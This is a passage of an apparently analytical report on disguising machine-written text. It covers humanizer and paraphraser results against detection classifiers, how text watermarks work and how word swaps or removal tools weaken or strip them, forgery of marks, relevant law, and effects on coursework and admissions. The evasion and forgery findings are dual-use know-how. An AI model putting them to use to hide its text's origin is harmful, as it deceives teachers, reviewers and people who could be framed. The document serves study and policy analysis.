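After paraphrasing, the classifier ranked texts better overall but caught fewer of them at a strict threshold, because the paraphraser made the machine texts' scores more alike. It added its own machine-like features to texts that had looked human, which raised AUROC, but it also lowered the scores of some of the highest-scoring texts, which are the ones a strict threshold catches. Anyone who judged this paraphraser by AUROC alone would conclude that it was useless for evasion, but it gave a small advantage.

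For the last column, Shill and Nandi also paraphrased the human texts, a step most studies leave out. Binoculars flagged 14% of these texts at a threshold that should flag 1%. Its AUROC for telling paraphrased machine text from paraphrased human text was 0.81, lower than before any paraphrasing. Much of the apparent gain therefore came from detecting the paraphraser's output, whoever had written the original. An honest writer who runs an essay through a paraphraser to improve the English risks being flagged as a result.

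Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, found a similar effect with trained classifiers. They had a small language model rewrite 200 ChatGPT answers from each of two collections, first lightly and then heavily, and scored the results with five classifiers. Light rewriting raised AUROC in nine of the ten combinations. (The paper's text says that it never lowered AUROC, but one classifier's fell from 0.990 to 0.951 on one collection.) After heavy rewriting, the classifiers still flagged between 65% and 92% of the answers. The top of that range is weak evidence of detection, because one of the classifiers gave even human answers in one collection an average score of 0.85. The models were also old and the questions simple, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. The more informative result is that light rewriting by another model often fails to disguise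 machine-written text.

Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, separated the origin of a text from the origin of its wording. They started from 1,800 human texts, including news articles, stories and web pages, and had four small open-weight models produce three more versions of each: a text the model wrote directly, the model's rewrite of that text, and the model's rewrite of the human original. The best two of their five classifiers, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, gave these results with false alarms held to 1%.

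| Version of the text | Fast-DetectGPT caught | Binoculars caught |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written directly | 91% | 94% |
| Machine-written, then rewritten by the same model | 78% | 83% |
| Human-written, then rewritten by a model | 31% | 15% |

Passing machine text through the same model again removed little of the evidence that a machine had written it. Human text that a model had reworded was far harder to detect, perhaps because the human author's choices of content and order survived. Perrone and Romano caution that the models changed the human texts much more than their own, which could explain some of the difference.

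Whether 15% is a failure depends on the rule being enforced. If a journal allows authors to polish their prose with AI, a classifier that ignores polished human text is working as it should. Commercial classifiers seem to behave differently. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Pangram flagged most of the human-written abstracts that a Google model had reworded. A statistical test that rarely flags polished text and a commercial product that often does can each score well or badly on a benchmark, depending on how the benchmark's makers label that text.

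Shill and Nandi conclude that casual paraphrasing no longer hides machine text from most classifiers, but that tools built for evasion still can. Humanizer companies claim to sell such tools.

### Near-total evasion on scientific abstracts

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* reports the most striking recent result in the humanizers' favour. Four researchers at the University of Notre Dame collected 642 published English abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. About half dated from 2013 to 2015, before chatbots, and the rest from 2023 to 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced three new versions of each: one reworded from the abstract alone, one reworded with the full article at hand, and one written from the article. The researchers scored the originals and the new versions with Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero at a threshold of 0.5, ran them all through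 version 11 of Undetectable AI's humanizer, and scored them again.

| Abstracts from | Classifier | Originals flagged | Light AI edits flagged | Machine versions missed | Missed after humanizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2015 | Pangram | 0% | 64.4% | 19.4% | 98.5% |
| 2013–2015 | GPTZero | 0% | 37.6% | 44.2% | 96.0% |
| 2023–2025 | Pangram | 14.9% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 96.6% |
| 2023–2025 | GPTZero | 8.9% | 48.5% | 38.4% | 96.1% |

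After humanizing, the false negative rate was at least 96% in every row. Pangram's average score for the newer abstracts fell to 0.03 or 0.04, so a slightly lower threshold would not have helped. The rank correlation between the two products' scores also fell, from above 0.7 to below 0.2, which suggests that little remained in the text for either to detect.

The "light edits" are abstracts that Gemini reworded without seeing the article, and the changes went beyond copy-editing. The researchers treat them as examples of permitted AI help, and they conclude that a writer who accepts such help runs a higher risk of punishment than a cheat who uses a humanizer. The arithmetic behind this comparison is fair, but the labels call for caution because the table counts the light edits both as human work that the classifiers wrongly flagged and as machine text that they should have caught.

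The classifiers did badly even allowing for the double counting. Even if every humanized text they still caught was a new abstract that Gemini had written from the article, the clearest case of machine writing, they would have missed at least 88% of those abstracts. Before humanizing, Pangram had missed fewer than 3% of them and GPTZero about 15%.

The flags on recent originals are harder to interpret, because some authors may have used AI and no one knows which. Pangram flagged 2% of the chemistry abstracts from 2023 to 2025 but 27% of those in theology. Since neither product flagged any of the older abstracts, AI use probably explains a good part of the rise. The cause of the difference between fields is less clear, because academic vocabulary is also associated with higher scores.

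The study's main limits are that it tested one humanizer in one configuration and used short texts of one type. The researchers also prompted OpenAI's small GPT-5 Nano model to serve as a rough third classifier. It missed 20% to 31% of the humanized versions, slightly fewer than before humanizing, but it was useless in practice because it also flagged 47% of the abstracts from before chatbots. Its results still fit the theory, because the humanizer had moved the texts away from the features that Pangram and GPTZero detect, and GPT-5 Nano was evidently responding to something else.

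### The same vendor in October

*Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) audited a public leaderboard that tests humanizers every month. In the October 2026 round, 11 commercial humanizers each rewrote the same 33 machine-written texts, including application essays, news articles and marketing copy. Seven commercial classifiers then estimated the probability that a human had written each rewrite. The average was 0.96 for the highest-scoring humanizer, 0.60 for StealthGPT and 0.13 for Undetectable AI.

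The conflict with the August study could come partly from how each one measures success. One averages a probability over seven classifiers, while the other counts the share of texts that two classifiers miss. A humanizer that fooled two classifiers completely and failed against the other five would average only 0.29. But this difference can't easily explain a score of 0.13. If Pangram was among the seven and judged these texts as it judged the humanized abstracts, it alone would have raised the average to about 0.14, even if the other six had given every text a zero.

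Differences between the texts are a more promising explanation. The abstracts were formal scientific prose, averaged 180 words and all came from one Google model. The leaderboard used blog posts, essays and business emails from six models. A humanizer may do well in one style and badly in another. The two tests may also have used different settings for Undetectable AI, since many humanizers offer several output styles.

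Makers of classifiers and humanizers both update their software without changing its name. The Notre Dame researchers used Pangram 3.2, and by October Pangram had retired even its successor, version 3.3.2. A classifier company can buy a humanizer, run thousands of texts through it and train on the results. Pangram's researchers did something similar for *DAMAGE*, when they trained a classifier to withstand humanizers. A famous humanizer is an obvious first target for such training, which would explain why one came last while a less famous product scored 0.96.

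Retraining and genre seem the most likely causes, but confirming this would take a test of old and new versions of both products on the same texts, which the published results don't provide. Rankings from a single month also deserve little trust. Another leaderboard, *AI Humanizer Benchmarks*, scored seven humanizers in September 2026 on a combination of evasion, preserved meaning and readability. The product it ranked last altered fewer numbers and names than any other in the October audit.

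A humanizer that worked in August may not work in October, and someone who can't test a disguised text on the classifier that will be used can't know whether it will pass. Teachers and editors can't rely on a low score either, because it may mean only that the writer used a humanizer that currently evades the classifier.

Wang and colleagues also tested humanized text with Jev, a general-purpose model that gives a probability for each answer to a multiple-choice question. They asked it who had produced each text. Its average probability of machine authorship was 0.88 for the 363 commercial rewrites and 0.86 for the humanizer that had scored 0.96 with the commercial classifiers. Jev flags too much human writing to be used alone, since it labelled 24% of human-written passages from US federal agencies as machine-written. But its results suggest that even the most successful humanizer left traces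 that the seven classifiers missed.

Rewriting also backfired on the federal passages, making AI-reworded text easier for two classifiers to catch, though harder for a third. For each of 92 human passages, the researchers took a version that a language model had reworded in a deliberately stereotypical AI style and rewrote it with an open humanizer, which anyone can download. Binoculars had barely separated the reworded versions from the human originals, with an AUROC of 0.54. After humanizing, its AUROC rose to 0.65 and Fast-DetectGPT's rose from 0.57 to 0.69, while Jev's fell from 0.94 to 0.86.

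### What humanizing does to the facts

Most tests of humanizers check whether a rewrite keeps the original's overall meaning, usually with software that compares the two. A rewrite can pass that check and still contain a wrong date. Wang and colleagues wrote a program that extracted numbers, names and passages in quotation marks from each source text and searched for them in the rewrite. Of the leaderboard's 33 texts, 20 contained at least one such detail. Each of the 11 commercial humanizers changed or dropped at least one of these details in 35% to 65% of those 20 texts. In September's round, which used different texts, the range was 19% to 50%.

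Changes to quotations account for much of this, and many were harmless. No humanizer kept more than 4 of the 15 quoted passages word for word, but only 6 of the 15 were statements by named people. The others included sample phrases from a blog post and placeholders in a cover letter template. The 11 humanizers altered numbers or names in 11% to 58% of the texts that contained any, and ten of them did so in at least a fifth.

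These figures are rough. With 20 texts per humanizer, a measured rate of 55% is compatible with a true rate from 34% to 74%. The researchers checked their program against AI annotators, not people, and in the stricter of two checks 16% of the alterations it reported were false alarms. The program also misses some real errors. One humanizer changed advice to rest two or three days before an event into advice to take it easy the day before, and the program did not flag this because the number two appeared elsewhere in the text.

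Humanizers that evade classifiers better may also alter more details, but 11 humanizers and 20 texts are too few to establish a trade-off. The October leader in evasion altered 13 of 56 numbers and 8 of 23 names, and no competitor did worse on either count. Undetectable AI, though, hardly evaded at all and still altered something in 55% of the texts. Across all 11 humanizers, the correlation between keeping details and seeming human was −0.46, with a confidence interval that just included zero.

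Rewriting doesn't always damage the facts. On the federal passages, which are dense with facts, the open humanizer kept at least 97% of the numbers and names. But it reworded at least two-thirds of the quotations, mostly statements by named people, despite instructions to leave them unchanged. The Notre Dame researchers didn't check whether their humanized abstracts kept their scientific meaning, so some of the 96% that passed as human may no longer have reported the right results. A spammer can ignore such errors, but a researcher who doesn't compare every figure and quotation with the original before submitting risks publishing a false result under their own name.

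## Text watermarks and how they are lost

A classifier relies on a text's style, which a humanizer can change. A watermark gives the company that runs the model another signal to test for. Several large AI companies started or expanded text watermarking in 2026 because a European law required it. Watermarks are easy to detect in long, unedited passages, but editing quickly weakens them.

### How a provider marks text

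A language model gives every candidate for the next token (a word or a piece of one) a probability, and the software running the model draws one at random according to those probabilities. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and…", which could continue with "overcast" or "grey". Readers rarely care which word they get, and a random number normally determines the choice.

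Watermarking changes the source of the random number used to pick each word. The software computes a number that looks random but isn't, using a secret key and the last few words of the text. It picks the next word with that number, then repeats the calculation for the word after. The result reads as ordinary prose and contains no hidden characters. Anyone with the key can redo the calculation on the finished text and check whether the word choices match it more often than chance would explain.

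Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, a method that Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024. OpenAI has built its own, called textGrain. textGrain's first author, Li Xiang, explained the principle to *China Science Daily* in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026). If a model is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold", for example, half of all possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70% and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged across all keys, the two words remain equally likely, but someone who knows the key can tell which word it made more likely each time.

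Watermarking doesn't seem to make the prose worse. According to Anthropic, Google DeepMind served watermarked text to some Gemini users and found no significant difference in their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If watermarking did make the prose worse, users would have a reason to switch to models without it.

This kind of watermark needs places where the model could choose among several words. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia…" only "Mathematica" is right, so that word can't carry a signal. Computer code and mathematics offer fewer choices than an essay, so they carry a weaker watermark.

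### The test for the mark

In 2023, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues proposed a simpler scheme in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Before each word, the software uses the key and the preceding text to choose a random fraction γ of the vocabulary as favoured words, then makes them slightly more likely to appear.

In an unmarked text of N words, about γN will be favoured by pure chance. The detector counts the actual number, G, and computes

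z = (G − γN) / √(γ(1 − γ)N)

The top of the fraction is the surplus of favoured words, and the bottom is the typical random variation in that count. If half the vocabulary is favoured, an unmarked 400-word text would have about 200 favoured words, give or take 10. A marked text of the same length with 65% favoured words has 260, so z = 60/10 = 6. About one in a billion unmarked texts would score that high.

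Suppose someone replaces half of the text with unmarked words. The surviving 200 words include 130 favoured ones and the new 200 include about 100, which makes 230. The surplus falls to 30 and z falls to 3. About one unmarked text in 740 would reach that score by chance.

| Text | Favoured words | z | Unmarked texts scoring as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 marked words | 260 | 6 | 1 in a billion |
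| 400 words, half replaced | 230 | 3 | 1 in 740 |
| 100 marked words | 65 | 3 | 1 in 740 |
| 1,600 words, half replaced | 920 | 6 | 1 in a billion |

The z-score grows only with the square root of the text's length, so a text that has lost half its marked words must be four times as long to give the same score. Mixing marked text with human writing also lowers the score. A 400-word marked passage inside a 4,000-word human report gives the whole document a z-score of only 1.9, although a detector that tests each section separately could still find the passage.

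As with a classifier, someone has to choose a threshold. At a z-score threshold of 2.33, which flags 1% of unmarked texts, the detector would catch about three in four of the half-replaced 400-word texts. At a stricter threshold of 4, it would catch about one in six.

A watermark test is less likely than a classifier to flag honest writers because of their style, even if they write formally or in a second language. The key picks the favoured words at random, so a person's style has almost no effect on the score, and the provider can calculate the false positive rate in advance.

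### What editing does to the signal

In OpenAI's tests of textGrain, with the false-alarm rate set at 1%, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of those of 400 tokens (roughly 300 words) (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). Detection was substantially lower for mathematics.

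Swapping words for synonyms reduced watermark detection much more than shortening the text did. In OpenAI's tests on 400-token texts, swapping 10% of the words cut detection from 92% to 66%, and swapping 25% cut it to 17%, according to 樊.

That is a steeper fall than the simple arithmetic predicts. A detection rate of 92% implies an average z of about 3.7, and losing a quarter of that should still leave detection near 68%. The fall is probably steeper because the test for each word also uses the words before it, so changing one word also spoils the test for the words after it. If each test depended on a word and the two before it, the predicted rates would be about 65% and 22%, close to what OpenAI measured. (This is a fit to two numbers, and textGrain may work differently.) The worked example above holds if someone replaces one block of text, but replacements scattered throughout would push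 z well below 3 for the same reason.

Mistral, a French AI company, published its own watermark and detector on December 2, 2026. Its *Keyrings and TextOrca* reports detection rates of 91–95% with the false-alarm rate set at 0.1%, a tenth of OpenAI's. The two companies tested different texts, so the figures don't show which watermark is better.

A thorough rewrite removes the mark. Anthropic concedes this, and adds that once someone has replaced every word, it is arguable whether the text is still AI-generated. That argument works for a person who rewrites by hand, but not for someone who has a second, unmarked model do it, since a machine still chose the words. Raschka, a machine-learning writer, points out that rewriting with a second model may make the prose worse, because that model can't detect which words carry the mark and has to change many of them.

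United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* describes two experiments on earlier watermarks. One, from a 2025 conference paper, rewrote mainly the words that the model had been most free to choose, and removed most of the mark while keeping the meaning. In the other, researchers at ETH Zurich in 2024 sent a marked model enough queries to work out its pattern approximately. They could then strip the mark from machine text or forge it onto human text more than 80% of the time, for less than $50. That success rate may not carry over to the systems that companies now use. But forgery is still a worry for anyone who treats a detected mark as proof, because a malicious person could use it to frame an honest writer.

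### The marking duty in the European Union

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable way. For models already on the market, companies had until December 2 to comply, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026), so the transition has only just ended.

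A code of practice sets out how to comply. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign still has to comply and must convince national authorities that its own approach is adequate, according to the European Commission. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. The Commission counted 266 by November 18, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Only 103 signed the section on marking and detection, so the total is a poor guide to how much text carries a mark. Most signed the section for organisations that publish AI content, including an airline and several Greek newspapers.

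The code also provides for digitally signed metadata, a record attached to a file that shows where it came from. This suits images, but text loses its metadata as soon as someone pastes it into an email, so identifying the origin of text depends almost entirely on the watermark.

The law requires solutions to be robust only "as far as this is technically feasible", and a May study for the European Commission (2026) found existing text techniques promising but immature. The code exempts texts under 200 tokens, which includes a typical product review, social media post or scam message. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, said that marking harms quality only in very short texts and that the drafters had discussed the threshold with major providers.

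The Act also exempts AI that only helps with standard editing, such as correcting grammar. Claude's watermark makes no such exception, and Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, objects that it marks the very text the law meant to exempt. The objection is right about the policy but probably overstates the effect. If Claude corrects a few commas, nearly all the words are still the writer's, and Claude has chosen too few to carry much of a watermark. Translation is a harder case, because Claude chooses every word. A chemist who writes a paper in Portuguese and has Claude translate it will submit a fully marked text, even though the ideas and the original sentences are hers.

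### Who marks text and who can check

Anthropic marks text worldwide, including text that developers generate through its programming interface (API), because it has no durable way to limit the mark to one region. On November 10, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* still listed four older supported models without a text watermark. By December 3, every model on the list had one, though Anthropic warns that six older models may not carry it reliably in every configuration.

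OpenAI took much longer to begin. By August 2024 it had had working prototypes of a text watermark for about two years but had not released one (Willison, 2024). In September 2026 it was still marking only images and audio. On October 5 it announced that it would mark eligible text from ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, in the EU over the following weeks. Elsewhere it leaves ChatGPT's text unmarked by default, and API customers in any country get the watermark only if they switch it on.

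Google uses SynthID-Text in Gemini and has published the code, so other developers can use it in their own models. Information Age reports that Google watermarks most of its AI-generated text.

| Provider | Text it marks | Who can test for the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude output worldwide, including the API | Eligible organisations, such as regulators, media, researchers and educational bodies, and some businesses |
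| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex in the EU; API output if the customer opts in | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
| Google | Most Gemini text | Journalists, researchers and media professionals on a waitlist, as of May 2026 |

The details of Google's waitlist come from the blogger mvidmar. A university can ask Anthropic for access, but an individual teacher who suspects an essay is machine-written mostly can't run these tests. Each detector finds only its own company's mark, so a full check would need several detectors. If four independent tests each flagged 1% of human essays by mistake, together they would flag almost 4%.

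OpenAI says it is keeping its detector off the public web because of missed watermarks and false positives. The restriction also makes evasion harder, because a person who has reworded a watermarked text can't easily check whether the mark is gone, whereas anyone can test a disguised text on Pangram before submitting it. If the detectors were open to every teacher, cheats could use them too. The EU code encourages companies to limit how many queries a user can make, which would at least slow down repeated testing.

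### Which actors a watermark reaches

Watermarks are most likely to expose casual users who submit a long text from a watermarked model with little or no editing. Examples are a student in Paris who pastes in a 1,000-word ChatGPT essay, once the rollout reaches her account, and an applicant anywhere who uses Claude for a personal statement. Both can be caught without ever having heard of watermarks if the university or employer has access to the right detector. A student in Ohio who uses ChatGPT leaves no text watermark by default.

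Users of open-weight models can avoid the watermark without rewriting anything. The software that chooses each word usually adds the watermark, and anyone who downloads a model controls that software. Google has published code that helps developers watermark text, but nobody has to use it. These schemes therefore don't cover propagandists who run their own models.

Content farms that buy text through OpenAI's API can leave the watermark off. Text from Claude's API is watermarked, but this affects content farms only if a search engine or platform checks for the mark. *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?* (Edwards, 2026) cites a British parliamentary briefing from earlier that year, which found that no major platform had begun to filter content by watermark.

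Humanizers built to evade style-based classifiers will often remove a watermark too, since they change far more than a quarter of the words. But a humanizer that runs on a watermarked model would replace the original watermark with a new one.

How useful a watermark test is to a teacher depends heavily on which models students use. Suppose 100 of 1,000 essays are machine-written, and the test catches 95% of watermarked texts and wrongly flags 1% of all others. If 50 of the machine-written essays come from models that add watermarks, the test produces about 48 correct flags and 9 false ones. If students have mostly moved to models without watermarks and only 10 essays carry one, it produces about 10 correct flags and 9 false ones. An essay that passes in the second case still has about a 9% chance of being machine-written, barely below the 10% chance before the test.

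A stricter threshold would remove most of the false flags, but it wouldn't catch the unmarked essays. A watermark is therefore useful for identifying people who made no effort to hide, but failing to find one is poor evidence that a person wrote the text.

### Removal tools and the law

Soon after Anthropic's announcement, the developer Guillaume Meyer released a tool that he says removes Claude's watermark. He says he objects to how Anthropic marks text and doesn't want to help fraud. Edwards, an honorary professor at the University of Glasgow who specialises in internet law, concludes that Meyer isn't breaking the AI Act. Article 50(2) puts the marking duty on providers of AI systems and doesn't forbid other people from removing a mark.

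If he has a contract with Anthropic, that is a bigger risk. The consumer terms forbid "bypassing any of our systems or protective measures", which Anthropic could interpret to cover the tool. It could then close his account or sue, although Edwards very much doubts it would want the bad publicity of a lawsuit. She also doesn't think the tool puts Anthropic in breach of the law, which requires only what is technically feasible.

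A humanizer company faces more legal risk than a developer who only deletes data. If its product uses a language model to generate new text for customers in the EU, the company is arguably a provider itself and would have to mark that text with the label its customers pay to avoid.

China goes further than the EU. Its Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since September 2025, forbid maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding the required labels, as well as supplying tools or services for doing so. The Measures require visible labels and hidden ones in file metadata. They encourage digital watermarks but do not require them. Supplying a tool that strips the required labels clearly risks breaking the ban if the tool's purpose is malicious. It is less clear whether the ban covers a paraphraser that happens to destroy a statistical watermark in the wording.

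California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect on the same day as the EU duty, probably doesn't cover text watermarks. As passed in 2024, it applies to images, video and audio, although Edwards describes it as requiring watermarks and free detection tools for text. From 2027 it also restricts large platforms from stripping provenance data out of content they host. Even where the Act applies, Edwards finds no criminal provision aimed at individual developers like Meyer.

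Removal tools may come to matter most as evidence in other disputes. Edwards expects consumer-protection and copyright lawyers to treat someone's use of one as damning evidence of wrongdoing. She also expects opposing lawyers to cite the same tools to make a court doubt what a watermark, or the lack of one, can prove.

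## Disguised text in education and research

A teacher sets an essay on *Hamlet* to learn what each student can do, and a chatbot's essay doesn't show that, however good it is. Admissions officers read personal statements for a similar reason. Universities, conferences and funders can also impose penalties that writers fear, and some use classifiers to decide whom to investigate. Writers therefore have more reason to evade classifiers in education and research than when their readers only want correct information. How much more depends on the text, because a journal's readers care less than a teacher does about who chose the words.

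### Coursework

Few universities forbid AI altogether. Ansari (2026), in *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence*, coded 55 policy documents, almost half of them British. Four prohibited AI by default, 24 permitted it within limits and 14 left the decision to teaching staff. Planning an essay with a chatbot can therefore be allowed in one course and count as misconduct in another. Submitting a chatbot's essay as one's own breaks the rules almost anywhere that the essay is meant to test writing.

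Official support for classifiers is weak in the same sample, where only 23 of the documents take a position on them. In 16 of those the institution rejects classifiers, in five it treats a score only as an indicator, and in one it requires their use. The sample isn't representative, because Ansari picked the documents for variety. Ansari also coded them alone with a language model's help, and about ten are publishers' policies for authors. Still, the counts suggest that many students have no official classifier to evade.

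Turnitin's tools found at least some evidence of AI writing in half of the student work they assessed, according to Times Higher Education's *AI usage higher among American students, finds Turnitin* (2026). The figure includes work in which students were allowed to use AI and leaves out AI text disguised well enough to evade the tools, so it doesn't measure the rate of cheating.

### All use and forbidden use

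In surveys, far more students say they use AI at all than say they use it in forbidden ways. Gallup's *AI Is Routine for College Students, Despite Campus Limits* (2026) covers 3,801 American students surveyed in October 2025, and Route Fifty's *Surveys highlight AI’s growth, uncertain future in higher education* (2026) adds how many of them used AI at schools that ban it. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) covers 1,054 full-time British undergraduates surveyed in December 2025. Dartmouth (2026) surveyed a national sample of 1,003 American students in September 2026.

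| Students | All use | Use more likely to break a rule |
|---|---|---|
| American, October 2025 | 57% use AI for coursework at least weekly | 27% of those at schools that ban AI use it weekly anyway |
| British, December 2025 | 94% have used AI to help with assessed work | 12% have put AI text directly into assessed work |
| American, September 2026 | 61% use AI to explain difficult concepts | 8% copy and paste AI text with little editing |

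Only 11% of Gallup's respondents said that their school banned AI, so the 27% of that group who used it weekly make up about 3% of all students. Another 42% said that their school discouraged AI, and almost half of them used it weekly, but ignoring discouragement isn't necessarily cheating. The 3% probably understates rule-breaking, because it leaves out students who broke an individual teacher's rule at a school with no general ban.

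The British figure has grown quickly, from 3% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Some of that text is legitimate, since some courses now expect students to use AI, and 15% of the students thought including it directly was acceptable. The survey also found that 25% of the students had generated text and then edited it before putting it into assessed work, but it didn't distinguish editing to improve the argument from editing to hide where the text came from.

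In a survey of American students, 8% admitted to pasting in AI text with little editing, but 50% thought their peers did it. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon (2026), who report the survey in the working paper *Impacts of AI in Higher Education*, call such gaps striking. The two numbers may conflict less than they seem to, because people under-report their own misconduct and a student who knows of a few offenders might reasonably say that "peers" do it. The belief has effects even if it is exaggerated: 39% said they felt they had to use AI because others did, and 70% said AI had made take-home work unfair.

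A larger British survey, of more than 6,000 students, asked directly about obeying a ban. Among those who used AI, 67% said they wouldn't use it on an assessment if told not to, according to Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (2026). Almost a third of all respondents said they didn't use AI in their studies, so the users who didn't give that assurance made up a little over a fifth of the sample. That is an upper limit on the share willing to break such a rule, because some of these users may have been unsure. Stephenson and Armstrong found almost no non-users a few months earlier, which shows how much the choice of sample and question matters.

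Figures from Igor Chirikov's 2024 survey, which UC Berkeley's Kapoor describes as the largest study of its kind, imply that about 6% of all students admitted cheating with AI, which is at the low end of the range.

### What a student gains and who pays

Students can get grades for work a chatbot wrote, and disguising the text helps them keep those grades. In a second study, Chirikov analysed more than 500,000 course enrolments at a large Texas university between 2018 and 2025. According to Gizmodo, he distinguishes between AI that helps a student who still does most of the work, AI that creates new kinds of task, and AI that replaces the work. All three can raise grades, but replacing the work doesn't build the skill that the grade is supposed to certify. Students can easily have AI do this for unsupervised essays, but not for supervised exams.

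Students who submit machine-written work may be the first to be harmed by it. Ansari cites a randomised trial of nearly 1,000 secondary-school mathematics students, in which those with unguided access to AI did much better during practice but worse on an exam taken without it. Classmates are also harmed when their honest work looks mediocre beside a chatbot's, as are employers who rely on the grade.

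Most of this harm doesn't require anyone to fool a classifier. At a university that has rejected classifiers, a student can do the same damage with undisguised text if the teacher doesn't notice. Disguise adds harm where a classifier would have caught the student or deterred them from trying. A student who trusts a humanizer has less reason to hold back. Deterrence seems to be real but weakening. Of the British undergraduates, 42% said the risk of being accused of cheating made them less likely to use AI, down from 53% a year earlier.

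### Who is left among the flags

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 essays are machine-written, and that a classifier catches 90% of undisguised machine text and wrongly flags 1% of human essays. It flags 180 guilty writers and 8 innocent ones. Now suppose that all 200 guilty writers disguise their essays and the classifier catches only 4% of them, about the rate in the University of Notre Dame's test of humanized abstracts. It then flags 8 guilty writers and the same 8 innocent ones. The table adds two cases in between.

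| Machine-written essays that are disguised | Guilty writers flagged | Innocent writers flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 8 | 4% |
| Half | 94 | 8 | 8% |
| 90% | 25 | 8 | 24% |
| All | 8 | 8 | 50% |

Disguise doesn't change the number of honest writers the classifier flags, which is eight in every row. It reduces the number of guilty writers flagged, so honest writers make up a larger share of the flagged group. A misconduct panel that was right to suspect 96% of the students in front of it is now right about half of them, and it can't tell from the score that this has happened.

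The share of correct flags falls slowly at first. Even when half of the cheats use a humanizer, 92% of flags are correct, so a university can't conclude that its flags are worthless just because humanizers exist. It would need to know how many cheats use one that works on its classifier, which is hard to find out. A clean score also becomes less informative as more cheats disguise their text. With no disguise, about 2.5% of unflagged essays are machine-written. When every machine-written essay is disguised, the share is 19.5%, almost the same as among all essays.

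Enforcement then falls more heavily on honest writers, however the university responds. If it changes nothing, half of its hearings are for innocent people, and 192 cheats keep their grades. Lowering the threshold until the false positive rate reaches 5% would flag 40 honest writers, and would catch few more cheats if the disguised essays score as low as human ones. If the university asks everyone for drafts and notes, 800 honest students have to document their work because of the other 200.

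The 1% is also an average, and the classifier flags honest writers far more often if they have a model reword their drafts. Suppose that 50 of the 800 honest students did this, in a course that allows it, and that the classifier flags 64% of their essays, as Pangram did with reworded abstracts. It would then flag 32 of these students and 1% of the other 750, or about 40 students who followed the rules, compared with 8 cheats. The 32 would be flagged because they used AI openly and saw no reason to disguise it.

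### Admissions essays

In a September 2026 study, Isley and colleagues examined 7,462 applications to an American master's programme from 2020 to 2025, each with five essays of 250 to 500 words. The programme already prohibited writing and translation help, and in 2023 it extended the ban to generative AI. Isley and colleagues counted an essay as AI-written only if GPTZero labelled it so with high confidence.

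In the three cycles before chatbots could have had much effect, GPTZero flagged almost nobody. The share of applicants with at least one flagged essay then rose by about 20 percentage points a year, reaching 56% in 2025. The share was 69.3% among international applicants and 38.6% among Americans. The researchers found no sign that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants more often in the earlier years, so the gap probably reflects a real difference in AI use. Essays improved after ChatGPT was released, mostly in grammar, style and clarity, and international applicants' essays improved most.

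Despite their better prose, applicants who used AI were less likely to be admitted. In 2023 and 2024, each AI-written essay was associated with a 7.7 percentage point lower chance of admission. Much of that difference arose because the users had weaker applications in other respects. After adjusting for around 400 variables from the full file, including grades, test scores and recommendation letters, Isley and colleagues found a difference of 1.5 points per essay, or about 3.5 points for the typical user, who submitted 2.32 AI-written essays. When they also adjusted for essay quality, the difference grew to 2.6 points per essay, or about 6 points for the typical user.

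These two estimates allow a rough guess at how much a good disguise would raise an applicant's score. The difference between them, 1.1 points per essay, is approximately what the better prose added. An applicant who kept the better prose but removed the signs of a chatbot would therefore move from 1.5 points below a comparable honest applicant to about 1.1 points above, which suggests why an applicant would disguise the text. The guess is uncertain because each estimate has a standard error of 0.6 points, unmeasured differences between applicants could account for part of the penalty, and a humanizer may make the prose worse.

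The admissions office ran no classifier, so a disguise would have to fool people. In the rating experiment, the five admissions officers each read up to 100 essays, about half of them AI-written, and rated both their quality and, on a six-point scale, their own suspicion that AI had written them. Each additional point of suspicion went with a quality rating about 0.12 points lower, even after adjustment for the essay's measured quality. Whether GPTZero had labelled the essay as AI-written made no detectable difference. The penalty therefore falls on honest applicants who write like a chatbot, but not on applicants who disguise AI text well.

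They were often wrong. Of the essays they placed on the AI side of the scale, GPTZero classified about a third as not AI-written. In a real applicant pool with a smaller share of machine-written essays, a larger proportion of their suspicions would be wrong. Applicants can't appeal such a judgement, because nobody has formally accused them.

Places are limited, so applicants who obeyed the rule also lose out to competitors who broke it and weren't suspected. Honest international applicants are probably hurt most, because they compete in imperfect English against many people whose English a chatbot has corrected. Still, essays were never a clean measure of unaided writing, since, as Isley and colleagues point out, applicants have long had help from mentors and teachers, which some can get much more easily than others. The programme overhauled its admissions process in the 2025 cycle after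 seeing the results.

### Research papers

Many publishers let authors use AI in moderation in preparing papers, as long as they declare it, according to *China Science Daily*. NeurIPS's position-paper track is stricter and bans machine-written prose outright. The difference makes sense, because a reader of a chemistry paper mainly needs the measurements to be real and the conclusions to follow from them. If both hold, a chatbot's sentences do little harm. Hidden machine authorship is more worrying when it conceals that nobody did the research.

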